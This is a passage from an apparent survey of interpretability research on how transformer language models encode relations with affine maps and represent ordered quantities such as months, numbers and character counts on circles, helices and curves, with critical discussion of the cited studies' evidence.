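Hernandez and colleagues also use a relation's map as what they call an attribute lens. They apply the map to any hidden state and decode the result with the unembedding, which gives an answer for that relation instead of the next token. When GPT-J processes "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports gives "basketball" at the name, and the lens for universities gives "Princeton".

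They tested it on two kinds of prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood. The first kind contained a false sentence twice, such as one saying that the capital of England is Oslo, followed by the start of the same sentence. The second kind contained the false sentence once, with an instruction to repeat it exactly. Each row covers 11,891 prompts.

| Method | True answer first | True answer in top three |
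|---|---|---|
| Model, repeated falsehood | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Attribute lens, repeated falsehood | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Model, instruction to repeat | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Attribute lens, instruction to repeat | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The lens reads the state at the last mention of "England", so the falsehood apparently leaves much of what the model represents about England intact. The name alone may activate facts about England regardless of the rest of the prompt, so this does not show that the model compares the true and false answers before it outputs "Oslo".

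Inverting a map helps find concepts. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) inverts the map for "is located in the country" and applies it to an object such as "China" to get a direction that detects places in China. Such directions classified better than standard probes and also affected the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) builds on this method to map concepts to the broader ones that contain them, using a separate map for each domain and level of the hierarchy.

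### Word forms

For some relations, the matrix W works almost as well without b. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) compared Ws with the full affine map in GPT-J, using a dataset of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each.

| Relations | Matrix alone | Affine map |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological, such as "fulfill" to "fulfillment" | 90% | 95% |
| All others | 40% | 61% |

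Adding a vector to the subject's state failed on morphology, so the matrix is necessary there. *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models* (2025), a shorter paper by the same authors, suggests that the matrix produces alternative forms of a word while b shifts the output to another concept. Results on the colours of things support this division. In a test of Llama-7b on several languages, the matrix alone scored 19% on colours, adding b to the subject's state scored 45%, and the affine map scored 70%.

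Copying could explain some of the morphology results, since a derived word may start with the same token as its base. Xia and Kalita reply that the matrix often produces the full form and generally ranks it above the bare stem. The result is weaker outside English. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the affine map 68%, so b matters more there than the English figures suggest. Xia and Kalita ran no causal tests and rely on the previously reported link between faithfulness and editing.

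### Compressing the maps

A separate matrix for every relation makes for a long description. GPT-J's matrices have about 16.8 million entries each, so 47 of them have about 788 million. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, compressed the whole collection to under one million numbers. In the simpler of their two designs, every matrix has the form

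W = P_out · (c₁M₁ + … + c_kM_k) · P_in

P_in compresses the subject's state to a few numbers, and P_out expands the result to full length. All relations share these two matrices and the small matrices M₁ to M_k. Only the weights c₁ to c_k differ between relations, and another shared matrix computes them from a vector for the relation's name. If the compressed states have 50 numbers and k is 30, the design has 607,480 parameters.

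Christ and colleagues measure faithfulness against the true answer rather than the model's own answer, which may partly explain why they report an average of only 0.41 for the original Jacobian method.

The compressed maps scored considerably higher than that, but the comparison favours them because they were trained on the dataset's true answers, while each Jacobian map used eight examples and no training. Results on held-out subjects are more informative. On an extended dataset of 79 relations, the compressed maps averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common answer. The maps beat this baseline in 49 relations, tied in 8 and did worse in 22. The compression is an impressive way to store the maps, but much of their score on new subjects can be achieved without any information about the subject.

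### Relations or properties

To find out why the maps compress so well, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps also worked on other relations' subjects. The maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and character traits were interchangeable, with scores of about 0.65, and the occupation map did better on traits than the traits' own map. Relations whose answers are countries formed another group, as did several kinds of antonyms. The same pattern of groups appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

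Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of X", rather than specific relations. The pattern of overlap between maps supports this, with some exceptions. When a relation has only two possible answers, a score of 0.65 could partly come from a map that usually gives the more common answer. Maps for the gender of named people formed a separate group from maps for the gender of roles, and the age relations had nothing in common. Some overlaps come only from spelling. For example, the map for a word's first letter also works on superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective.

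If the maps represent properties, a compressed model should handle a new relation only when it has seen a similar one. Christ and colleagues held out 20 relations and had the model build a map for each from its name. It beat the majority baseline on 15, all of which had a nearly interchangeable map among the training relations. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "number plus 6", the model built maps for other additions and subtractions that gave the right answer 96% of the time. As in Paccanaro and Hinton's example, these relations vary in a regular way, so a missing one can be inferred from the others.

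A stricter test of the property account requires subjects with two different answers of the same type. Rohweder and colleagues ran such a test on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo-3-7B correctly names both cities for all 22. The researchers split each relation's map into its matrix term, βWs, and its constant, b, then swapped the matrix terms between the capital and largest-city relations. The table shows the number of correct answers.

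| Combination | Capitals | Largest cities |
|---|---|---|
| Own constant and own matrix | 12 | 12 |
| Own constant, matrix from the other city relation | 12 | 8 |
| Own constant, matrix from "official currency" | 6 | 5 |
| Constant alone | 0 | 0 |

Combining the constant b for capitals with the matrix for largest cities produced as many capitals as before. If the matrix determined the relation, the combination should have produced largest cities. So the relation seems to depend mainly on b, and the matrix supplies information about the country that several relations can use.

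Apart from normalisation, the unembedding gives each token a score that is the sum of a part from b and a part from βWs. Suppose the constant b for capitals adds 3 to "Canberra" and "Ottawa" and 0 to "Sydney" and "Toronto", while the matrix term for Australia adds 2 to "Canberra", 3 to "Sydney" and 0 to the Canadian cities. "Canberra" then scores highest with 5, followed by "Sydney" and "Ottawa" with 3 and "Toronto" with 0. If the constant instead adds 3 to the largest cities, "Sydney" and "Toronto", then "Sydney" scores highest with 6.

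On this reading, "country of X" fairly describes many matrices, but the complete map can still separate two relations with the same type of answer. The evidence is limited to small samples from one model, and Rohweder and colleagues chose β partly on overlapping data. A second exchange, between an athlete's sport and playing position, gave similar results, but the constant alone produced the right answer in about a quarter of cases. English morphology seems to work differently, since the matrix alone is enough.

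### Answers for subjects that do not exist

A constant that favours a whole class of answers would also produce plausible answers about unknown subjects. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations. One model placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. The more linear a relation was, the more often models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

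Lu and colleagues measure linearity by how much closer, in cosine similarity, an affine map's output is to the object's state than the subject's own state is. A map that ignored the subject and always predicted the average object would score well if the objects had similar states, as countries might. High linearity could therefore partly mean that a relation has a narrow range of answers, which would also make models more likely to guess. Lu and colleagues report that their measure predicts more than simple statistics of the answers, but they cannot fully separate the two explanations. They present the finding as a correlation and have no direct evidence that models use such maps to invent answers.

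### Predicting which relations are linear

Rohweder and colleagues asked whether one can predict a relation's faithfulness without using the relation at all. Their entity lens is the second term of their formula for the map, without β and with a neutral prompt:

lens(s) = average of J_i(s − s_i)

They compute the Jacobians on prompts such as "Spain is known for", using other subjects of the same type. Decoding the result shows what the model associates with this subject in particular. For each relation, they then rank the model's answer among all tokens. The median rank was about 7 for capitals and about 32,000 for CEOs.

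Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation between this score and faithfulness was 0.74. It rose to 0.78 after accounting for how many subjects share each answer and how common the answer tokens are. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linearity depends largely on what the subject's state already contains, not on the relation.

The prediction is useful but less reliable than one would expect from the headline figure. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. Decoding the subject's state directly with the logit lens did better in Qwen3 8B (0.79, against 0.66) but much worse in OLMo (0.21). The correlation also depends on the exact prompt. For Qwen3 8B, eight versions of the neutral prompt gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73, and the researchers added a line break to the original prompt after it had given only 0.34.

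Frequency in the training data is another predictor. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that, at every stage of training, linear maps form for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training texts. Using OLMo's training data, Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with this co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. Their test on capitals and largest cities is consistent with this. For each relation, the maps were correct for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset and 5 of the 13 they added, which are rarer in text.

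Strong associations mostly do not explain differences between facts within a relation, although they should if they make facts linear. The median correlation between the lens's ranking of a fact and the map's was only 0.24, and for some relations it was negative. Rohweder and colleagues attribute much of this to the dataset. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was a fragment of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm shares the actor's name. The star "rho01 Cnc" brought up computer-controlled machining.

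The lens also does not fully explain the worst relations. Faithfulness for fathers, mothers and CEOs was 26 to 38 percentage points below its prediction. Almost every subject in these relations has a different answer. A constant can narrow the options to a few sports or continents, but it cannot usefully narrow down hundreds of names. The first-token criterion makes the task harder because the map has to produce a father's first name, which may carry little information about who he is.

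### A geometric theory of recall

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why affine maps should work. It proves that a one-layer transformer can store facts in the subjects' vectors. With N subjects and R relations, vectors of length 6R·log N + 1 are enough. One common account holds instead that feed-forward blocks store facts like a lookup table, which requires the number of weights to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

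In this construction, each subject's vector contains a separate block of numbers for each relation, which encodes the answer. The feed-forward network only selects the right block. Suppose a subject has the number 0.8 in its birthplace block and 0.3 in its occupation block. A ReLU neuron can compute max(0, x − 1 + g), where x is the stored number and g is 1 if the question asks about that block's relation and 0 otherwise. A question about birthplace then gives 0.8 from the first block and 0 from the second. Once the relation is fixed, the answer is a linear function of the subject's vector, although the network as a whole is nonlinear.

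Small models learned similar solutions during training. Ravfogel and colleagues assigned 4,096 subjects random answers for up to 16 relations. Models with 128-dimensional vectors memorised every answer, and a separate linear map for each relation recovered almost all the answers from the subjects' vectors. When the subject vectors were random and kept fixed during training, 16 relations required at least 512 dimensions.

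In the strongest test, the researchers froze the trained network, drew new random facts and computed subject vectors to encode them. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it had learned to select answers as well as store them. To edit single facts, the researchers had to discard the weak directions of the inverse map, as Hernandez and colleagues did in GPT-J.

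The evidence from pretrained models is more limited. Ravfogel and colleagues trained affine probes of rank up to 512 to predict the unembedding direction of the answer's first token from the subject's state. They used a public collection of Wikipedia facts and kept only those for which the right token was among the model's top three predictions. The probes ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, compared with 14% to 18% for the majority baseline. The probes show that the subject's state contains the information in linear form, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not test whether these models use it, and they describe this evidence as correlational.

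The theory makes the failures on fathers and CEOs more puzzling. In the small models, each relation had a different answer for every subject, with 4,096 possible answers, yet linear maps recovered nearly all of them. A large set of unique answers alone therefore does not prevent linear storage. Real models may not store such rare facts in the subject's state, and may instead look them up after processing the relation. The linear structure could also be present, but eight examples may be too few to find it.

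Lu and colleagues fitted regression maps to more examples and also got low scores for fathers and CEOs. This favours the first explanation, but they still had far fewer training pairs than the hidden states have dimensions. Training a probe on thousands of companies whose CEOs the model knows, and testing it on others, would help decide between the two explanations.

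## Rotations and curved representations

Paccanaro and Hinton's circle of digits came from a method built around matrices, but researchers have also found circles, helices and more complicated curves in the hidden states of transformers, where they represent months, numbers and positions in a line of text. Rotation is the natural operator on such shapes. Finding the shape is much easier than showing that a model rotates it.

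### The clock

Each hour h can be represented as a point on a circle at an angle of 30h degrees, with state (cos 30h°, sin 30h°). Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees. Adding five hours rotates the state by 150 degrees to 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The rotation matrix has the rows (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.87), and it maps the state for nine o'clock, (0, −1), to the state for two o'clock, (0.5, 0.87).

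When the hours lie on a circle, no single added vector can move every hour forward by five. Getting from nine to two requires adding (0.5, 1.87), but getting from three to eight requires adding the opposite vector, (−0.5, −1.87). If the hours lay on a straight line, an added vector could take nine to fourteen, but only a nonlinear step could then bring fourteen back to two.

The rotation is a linear map because the number of hours to add is fixed. If the model has to read both numbers from the text, it needs

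cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

and a similar formula for the sine. These formulas multiply parts of one state by parts of another, which no linear map of the two states can do. A model that adds in this way therefore needs its nonlinear parts.

Circles can also help represent quantities that don't repeat. A helix combines a circle with a straight axis. Adding five then means rotating by a fixed angle around the circle and moving a fixed distance along the axis, so the operator is affine.

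*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that traces such shapes to symmetries and correlations in the training data. Text about December relates to text about January roughly as text about June relates to text about July. If the similarity of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the directions of greatest variance are sine and cosine waves, and each pair of waves forms a circle.

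### From small networks to months of the year

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traces the idea to experiments on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that one-layer transformers generalise on this task when they learn to represent numbers on a circle. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained the computation with the trigonometric formulas above, and it became known as the Clock algorithm.

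The same year, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks with the same circles use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which starts by adding the two states. Nine o'clock plus five o'clock is (0, −1) + (−0.87, 0.5) = (−0.87, −0.5). This vector is at 210 degrees, halfway between the two hours, and doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, or two o'clock again. The method fails on this circle for opposite hours such as nine and three, because their states add to zero.

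Engels and colleagues (2024) found that larger language models also represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning the circle of months by half. The features involved repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, not every 12. At layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that feed-forward block, compute these sums for all the cyclic concepts tested, with a separate group for each period.

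The model's mistakes fit this account. Todd and colleagues found that it answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of questions when sums went up to 96. A model that rotated a circle of twelve months would have no particular difficulty passing December. So a circle in the hidden states does not show that the model rotates it, even when the task seems to call for rotation.

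### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right. In GPT-J's states for single numbers, they found a roughly straight component along with waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because the wave was large and partly because we count in tens. Their model of the state for a number a is

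state = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …)

with one cosine and one sine for each period T, which makes nine functions in all. Linear regression gives the matrix C. For the number 27, the circle with period 10 is at 252 degrees, the one with period 5 at 144, the one with period 2 at 180, and the one with period 100 at 97.2. Adding 5 turns the first circle by 180 degrees, brings the second back to where it started, turns the third by half and the last by 18 degrees.

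To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the state at that number with the helix's approximation of the state for the right number. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. The table gives the result at the best layer for several tasks. It also gives results for four other replacements: the real state, and approximations using the circles without the straight component, the nine directions of greatest variance, or a polynomial with nine terms.

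| Task | Real state | Helix | Circles | Nine directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

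For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the real state's effect, and it works almost as well without its straight component. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order does not have this effect, so the formula cannot fit just any arrangement of the numbers. The helix also works on numbers left out of the fit. But on multiplication and division it does worse than the nine directions of greatest variance, so the states must contain information about numbers that the helix does not capture.

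Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. The state at each number's token contains that number's helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum.
4. Blocks 19 to 27 and a few heads turn that helix into token scores.

The evidence for the outline is good. At some layers, the nine-function helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's state better than the 27 directions of greatest variance did. Restoring 20 of the 448 attention heads achieved 83.9% of the effect of restoring them all, and restoring 11 of the 28 feed-forward blocks achieved 95%. The model could complete 80% of the prompts with about 1% of the neurons. The inputs to these neurons are periodic in a, b and a + b, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the inputs with fitted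 waves preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance.

The evidence is weakest for the third step, which is the one that would involve a rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the trigonometric multiplication in the model. They found the sum's helix at the last token, but any method that writes the answer in the model's usual format for numbers would produce it, including a lookup table. Nikankin and colleagues have argued that models add with a collection of heuristics. The sum's helix also had weaker effects in Llama than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's gated feed-forward blocks allow other methods.

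GPT-J's mistakes suggest that the circles matter. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. A shift of 10 leaves a number's position unchanged on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and moves it by only 36 degrees on the circle with period 100. Failure to carry a one did not explain these errors, so Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they arise in the last step, where the model converts the helix into an answer.

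They also examined why a model would use circles when addition on a straight line seems simpler. The line they fitted to GPT-J's number states explained 99.7% of the variance in the first 50 main directions. But adding numbers by adding their positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. Small errors matter a great deal on a line because neighbouring numbers are close together, whereas on the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart.

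### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed study of a model computing with curves. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text whose lines have limited width. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written. It receives tokens, not characters, so none of these numbers appears in its input.

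The model represents character counts along a curve, even though a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts them with an explained variance of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles, and six directions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. Ten sparse features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, which get longer as the count rises. For example, one feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65.

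Normalisation is one reason to prefer a curve to a straight line. Suppose the state for count i were (10, i), so that the states lay on a straight line. After normalisation only the direction matters, so counts 1 and 2 would differ by 5.6 degrees, but counts 149 and 150 by only about 0.03 degrees. A curve that bends back on itself can keep neighbouring counts distinct without very long vectors.

Ideally, each count's representation would be similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all the others, but that takes far more than six dimensions. For counts arranged in a closed loop, Gurnee and colleagues found that the best approximation in a few dimensions is a rippled curve. As two points on the curve get further apart, their similarity falls below zero and then rises again. The model's real states show the same pattern.

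The best approximation is a set of circles that turn at different speeds, much like the number helix. A single matrix can therefore move every count to the next one by turning each circle through its own angle, which would not be possible for an arbitrary curve with as many bends. Claude's curve is close to this ideal, since sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of best-fitting directions.

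### How attention heads build the curve

The count starts from the lengths of single tokens, which the initial vectors already contain. Attention heads then have about four times as much effect on the count as the feed-forward blocks.

For example, one head in the first layer attends to the newline token at the end of the previous line for about the first four tokens of a line. It then writes towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80, which is a reasonable estimate near the start of a line. As the line grows, the head spreads its attention over recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, it writes towards a count of about 40. It also raises the estimate if the tokens it attends to are long and lowers it if they are short.

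Other heads do the same with different ranges. Each first-layer head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum can bend. If one head moves the state right during the first 40 characters and another moves it up during the next 40, the path has a corner. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an explained variance of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads use the first layer's estimate, which makes the final curve sharper.

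### Turning one curve to meet another

The model stores the line width on a second curve at newline tokens. To detect whether the end of a line is near, it must compare a count i at the current token with a width k at an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose query-key matrices make this comparison.

A single circle shows the principle. Suppose each character is worth 2 degrees on both curves, and a head's query-key matrix turns the count by 10 degrees before taking the inner product. The score is then

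cos(2(i + 5 − k)°)

which is highest when exactly five characters remain. A count of 45 matches a width of 50, and a count of 75 matches a width of 80, so one rotation works for every line width. With one-dimensional representations, the product would simply grow with both numbers and have no peak at any particular distance.

The extra bends in the curve help distinguish nearby character counts. On one slow circle, a count that is off by 20 characters still scores cos 40°, or 0.77. On a second circle that turns four times as fast, the same error scores cos 160°, or −0.94, so the average of the two scores is close to zero.

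The weights of the real heads match this picture. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each count and each width, and compared the probe directions before and after applying the query-key matrix. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity was highest when count and width were equal, but never above about 0.25. After applying the matrix of one such head, it reached nearly 1, and the best match for each width was a slightly smaller count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern. This rise in similarity also indicates that the matrix both rotates one curve and discards much of what the two sets of probes do not share.

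A single head cannot measure the remaining space precisely. One head's output was almost the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model therefore uses several heads that rotate the representation of the count by different amounts. One head best distinguishes values from 10 to 20, and another best distinguishes values from 5 to 15. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum is a two-dimensional curve on which the values are evenly spaced.

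### Deciding with a flat boundary

The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that, about 90% of the way through the model, these two quantities are represented along nearly perpendicular sets of directions.

If the first coordinate is the remaining space and the second is the word's length, then with 8 characters left, a word that needs 10 gives the state (8, 10) and a word that needs 3 gives (8, 3). The diagonal where the two numbers are equal separates words that fit from words that don't, and the sign of length minus space, a weighted sum of the coordinates, shows which side a state is on. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the state would contain only their sum, and 8 characters of space with a 10-character word would look the same as 10 characters of space with an 8-character word.

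A flat boundary in three dimensions, computed from average states, separated real line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is only part of the explanation, since the model must also handle multi-token words and cases where more than one next word is plausible.

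### Interventions and visual illusions

Deleting the directions that contain the character count greatly increased the model's loss where the next token was a newline, and had little effect elsewhere. In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average state for 42 characters in the "aluminum" example and added the average for another count. Changing six dimensions at the last two tokens, in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar tests worked for the space remaining on the line.

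These experiments show that the model uses the curves, but they do not test the rotation itself, because they replace one point on a curve with another and leave the query-key matrices unchanged. Evidence for the rotation comes from the weights and from the heads' attention, which peaked at different distances from the end of the line. A direct test would be to change the angle in one head's query-key matrix and check whether the model breaks lines a few characters too early.

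Another experiment did test a prediction about the counting heads. Some of them also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to code. If these heads rely on finding the last newline, "@@" in ordinary prose should draw their attention away from it. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" in the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, and the model no longer predicted a line break. They call this a visual illusion, comparing it to drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

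They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most only moderately lowered the probability of a newline, which was originally 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more. The same method also made the model misjudge which of two texts was shorter.

### Reproductions in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the first part of the study on 1,000 web documents with 150-character lines. The table shows how often models predicted line breaks correctly, which layer's linear probe predicted the count best, how much variance that probe explained, and how consistently the average state turned in one direction from each count to the next.

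| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer | Explained variance | Steps in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 5 | 0.79 | 99% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | not given |
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20% | 6 | 0.36 | 58% |

The range for GPT-2 covers four model sizes. Even the largest did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m, a gap T-Tech attributes to differences in training data. GPT-2's states also turn in a consistent direction hardly more often than expected by chance. The curve is thus clear in the models that can do the task but weak at best in GPT-2, which can't.

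The open models differed from Claude in two ways. The count was never clearest in their first two layers, and three directions captured at least 94% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, whereas six were needed for 95% in Claude. T-Tech also reports that the curve makes one full turn about every 155 characters in the better models. This may be a product of the test, because all the lines had 150 characters and the main directions of any smooth curve tend to show waves about as long as the curve itself. The curve turns clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others, but this difference is not meaningful because the sign of each main direction is arbitrary.

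Unlike T-Tech, Todd and colleagues ran causal tests. When they deleted the three main directions of the count at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's line breaks became much less accurate at every width they tested. Deleting three random directions had almost no effect.

Todd and colleagues then tested whether a more regular curve would improve the model. They trained small additions to its weights solely to move the states at layer 5 towards a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. They did the same for the month questions, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For comparison, they also gave the model ordinary training on the correct answers. Finally, they copied the improved helix or circle coordinates from a trained model into the original one.

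| Model | Line breaks: average error in characters | Months: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 36.3% |
| Trained on answers | 4.6 | 71.9% |
| Trained on the shape | 7.3 | 73.3% |
| Original with improved coordinates | 12.9 | 37.3% |

Surprisingly, training on the shape alone works, and Todd and colleagues see this as support for the earlier accounts of these tasks. But the last row shows that the tidier shape did not itself improve the answers, so training must also have changed something outside the targeted directions. For the months, transferring the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. The result therefore supports a connection between the shape and the skill more than it supports any particular operator on the shape.

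### Other ordered quantities

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They examined the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, rows and columns in tables, and the size of numbers. For brackets and table columns, a single direction explained over 90% of the variance between average states. Indentation needed two or three directions. The size of numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order.

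Bassi and Tomar think the first two cases replicate the curve for character counts, but if one direction explains nearly all the variance, the averages lie almost on a straight line. In Gemma-2-2B, the states for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 was distinct, so the main direction may mostly separate "outside any bracket" from "inside one". The probes for bracket depth were at least 99% accurate in training but only 53% to 57% accurate on new tokens.

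They also looked for heads that "twist" the representation. To score a head, they measured the distances between the average states before and after applying its query matrix, then subtracted the correlation between the two sets of distances from one. The highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen and no more than 0.33 in any Gemma model. Qwen's twisting heads kept the indentation levels in order, but its heads with high scores for number size did not keep the numbers in order.

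However, this score cannot detect a rotation, since a head that only rotated the curve would keep all distances the same and score 0. A high score means the head stretches or flattens the arrangement. The score also leaves out the key matrix, which Gurnee and colleagues needed to show that a head lines up two curves. Bassi and Tomar's causal test measures whether a probe can still read the quantity, not whether the model's output changes. Their results indicate that models represent ordered quantities in various forms, but do not show whether heads in these models compute by rotation.

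### How the curve forms in training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break synthetic text at a fixed width. The curve representing character counts appeared fairly suddenly, at the same time as accurate line breaks. Deleting the directions that encode the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

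During the transition, updates to the attention weights had low rank, and the loss briefly curved downwards in one direction. Both are signs of leaving a saddle point, a place where the loss is nearly flat but can still fall in some direction. Smaller initial weights delayed the transition.

The timing is good evidence that this model's curve and its skill developed together. But every line had the same width, so the model could learn one fixed threshold instead of comparing a count with a varying width. The experiment therefore does not show how heads learn to rotate one curve to align with another.

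### Rotations between sentences

The rotations so far act on numbers and positions. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, claim that changes of meaning are consistent rotations too. They studied negation, conditionality (turning a statement into an "if" statement) and politeness in seven languages, using three models that convert a whole sentence into one vector. Each vector has length 1 and so lies on a sphere. Their method has four steps:

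1. For each pair of sentences, such as a statement and its negation, find the shortest arc on the sphere from the first vector to the second.
2. Rotate the sphere so that the first vector lands on a fixed reference point, and record the arc's direction and length there.
3. Average these arcs over all the pairs.
4. For a new sentence, rotate the average arc back to that sentence's vector and follow it.

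The result resembles the instruction "go 20 degrees north-east" on a globe, which produces a different movement through space from each starting point. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and real vectors was 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionality and 0.76 for politeness. These averages include cases where the arc came from one language and the test sentences from another.

Freenor and Alvarez compared this method with two others. One averages the arcs without first rotating them to a common point, which is close to adding a fixed vector and rescaling the result to length 1. The other fits a single rotation of the whole sphere. BLiMP and SICK are collections of English sentence pairs that test grammar and meaning, respectively.

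| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcs from a common point | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Average displacement | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| One rotation for all sentences | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.62 |

Elsewhere the paper gives lower SICK scores for its own method, from 0.62 to 0.74 depending on the model. Even with the higher figure, rotating to a common point adds almost nothing to a simple average displacement. A single rotation applied to every sentence, which would be the clearest example of a rotation operator, fails across languages. These results support a consistent shift in meaning, but not a consistent rotation.

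The comparison also lacks an identity baseline, which might score well because a sentence and its negation share most of their words.

Even a better result would be weak evidence about how a language model works inside. Any two vectors of the same length are related by some rotation, so setting every length to 1 guarantees that each change of meaning can be described as a rotation, but hidden states in the residual stream vary in length. Sentence vectors also summarise finished texts, and the model computes the vector for "The door is not open" without computing the one for "The door is open". Most importantly, an embedding model has no layers after the sentence vector in which rotating it could have an effect, whereas Gurnee and colleagues could change a character count and watch the next token change.
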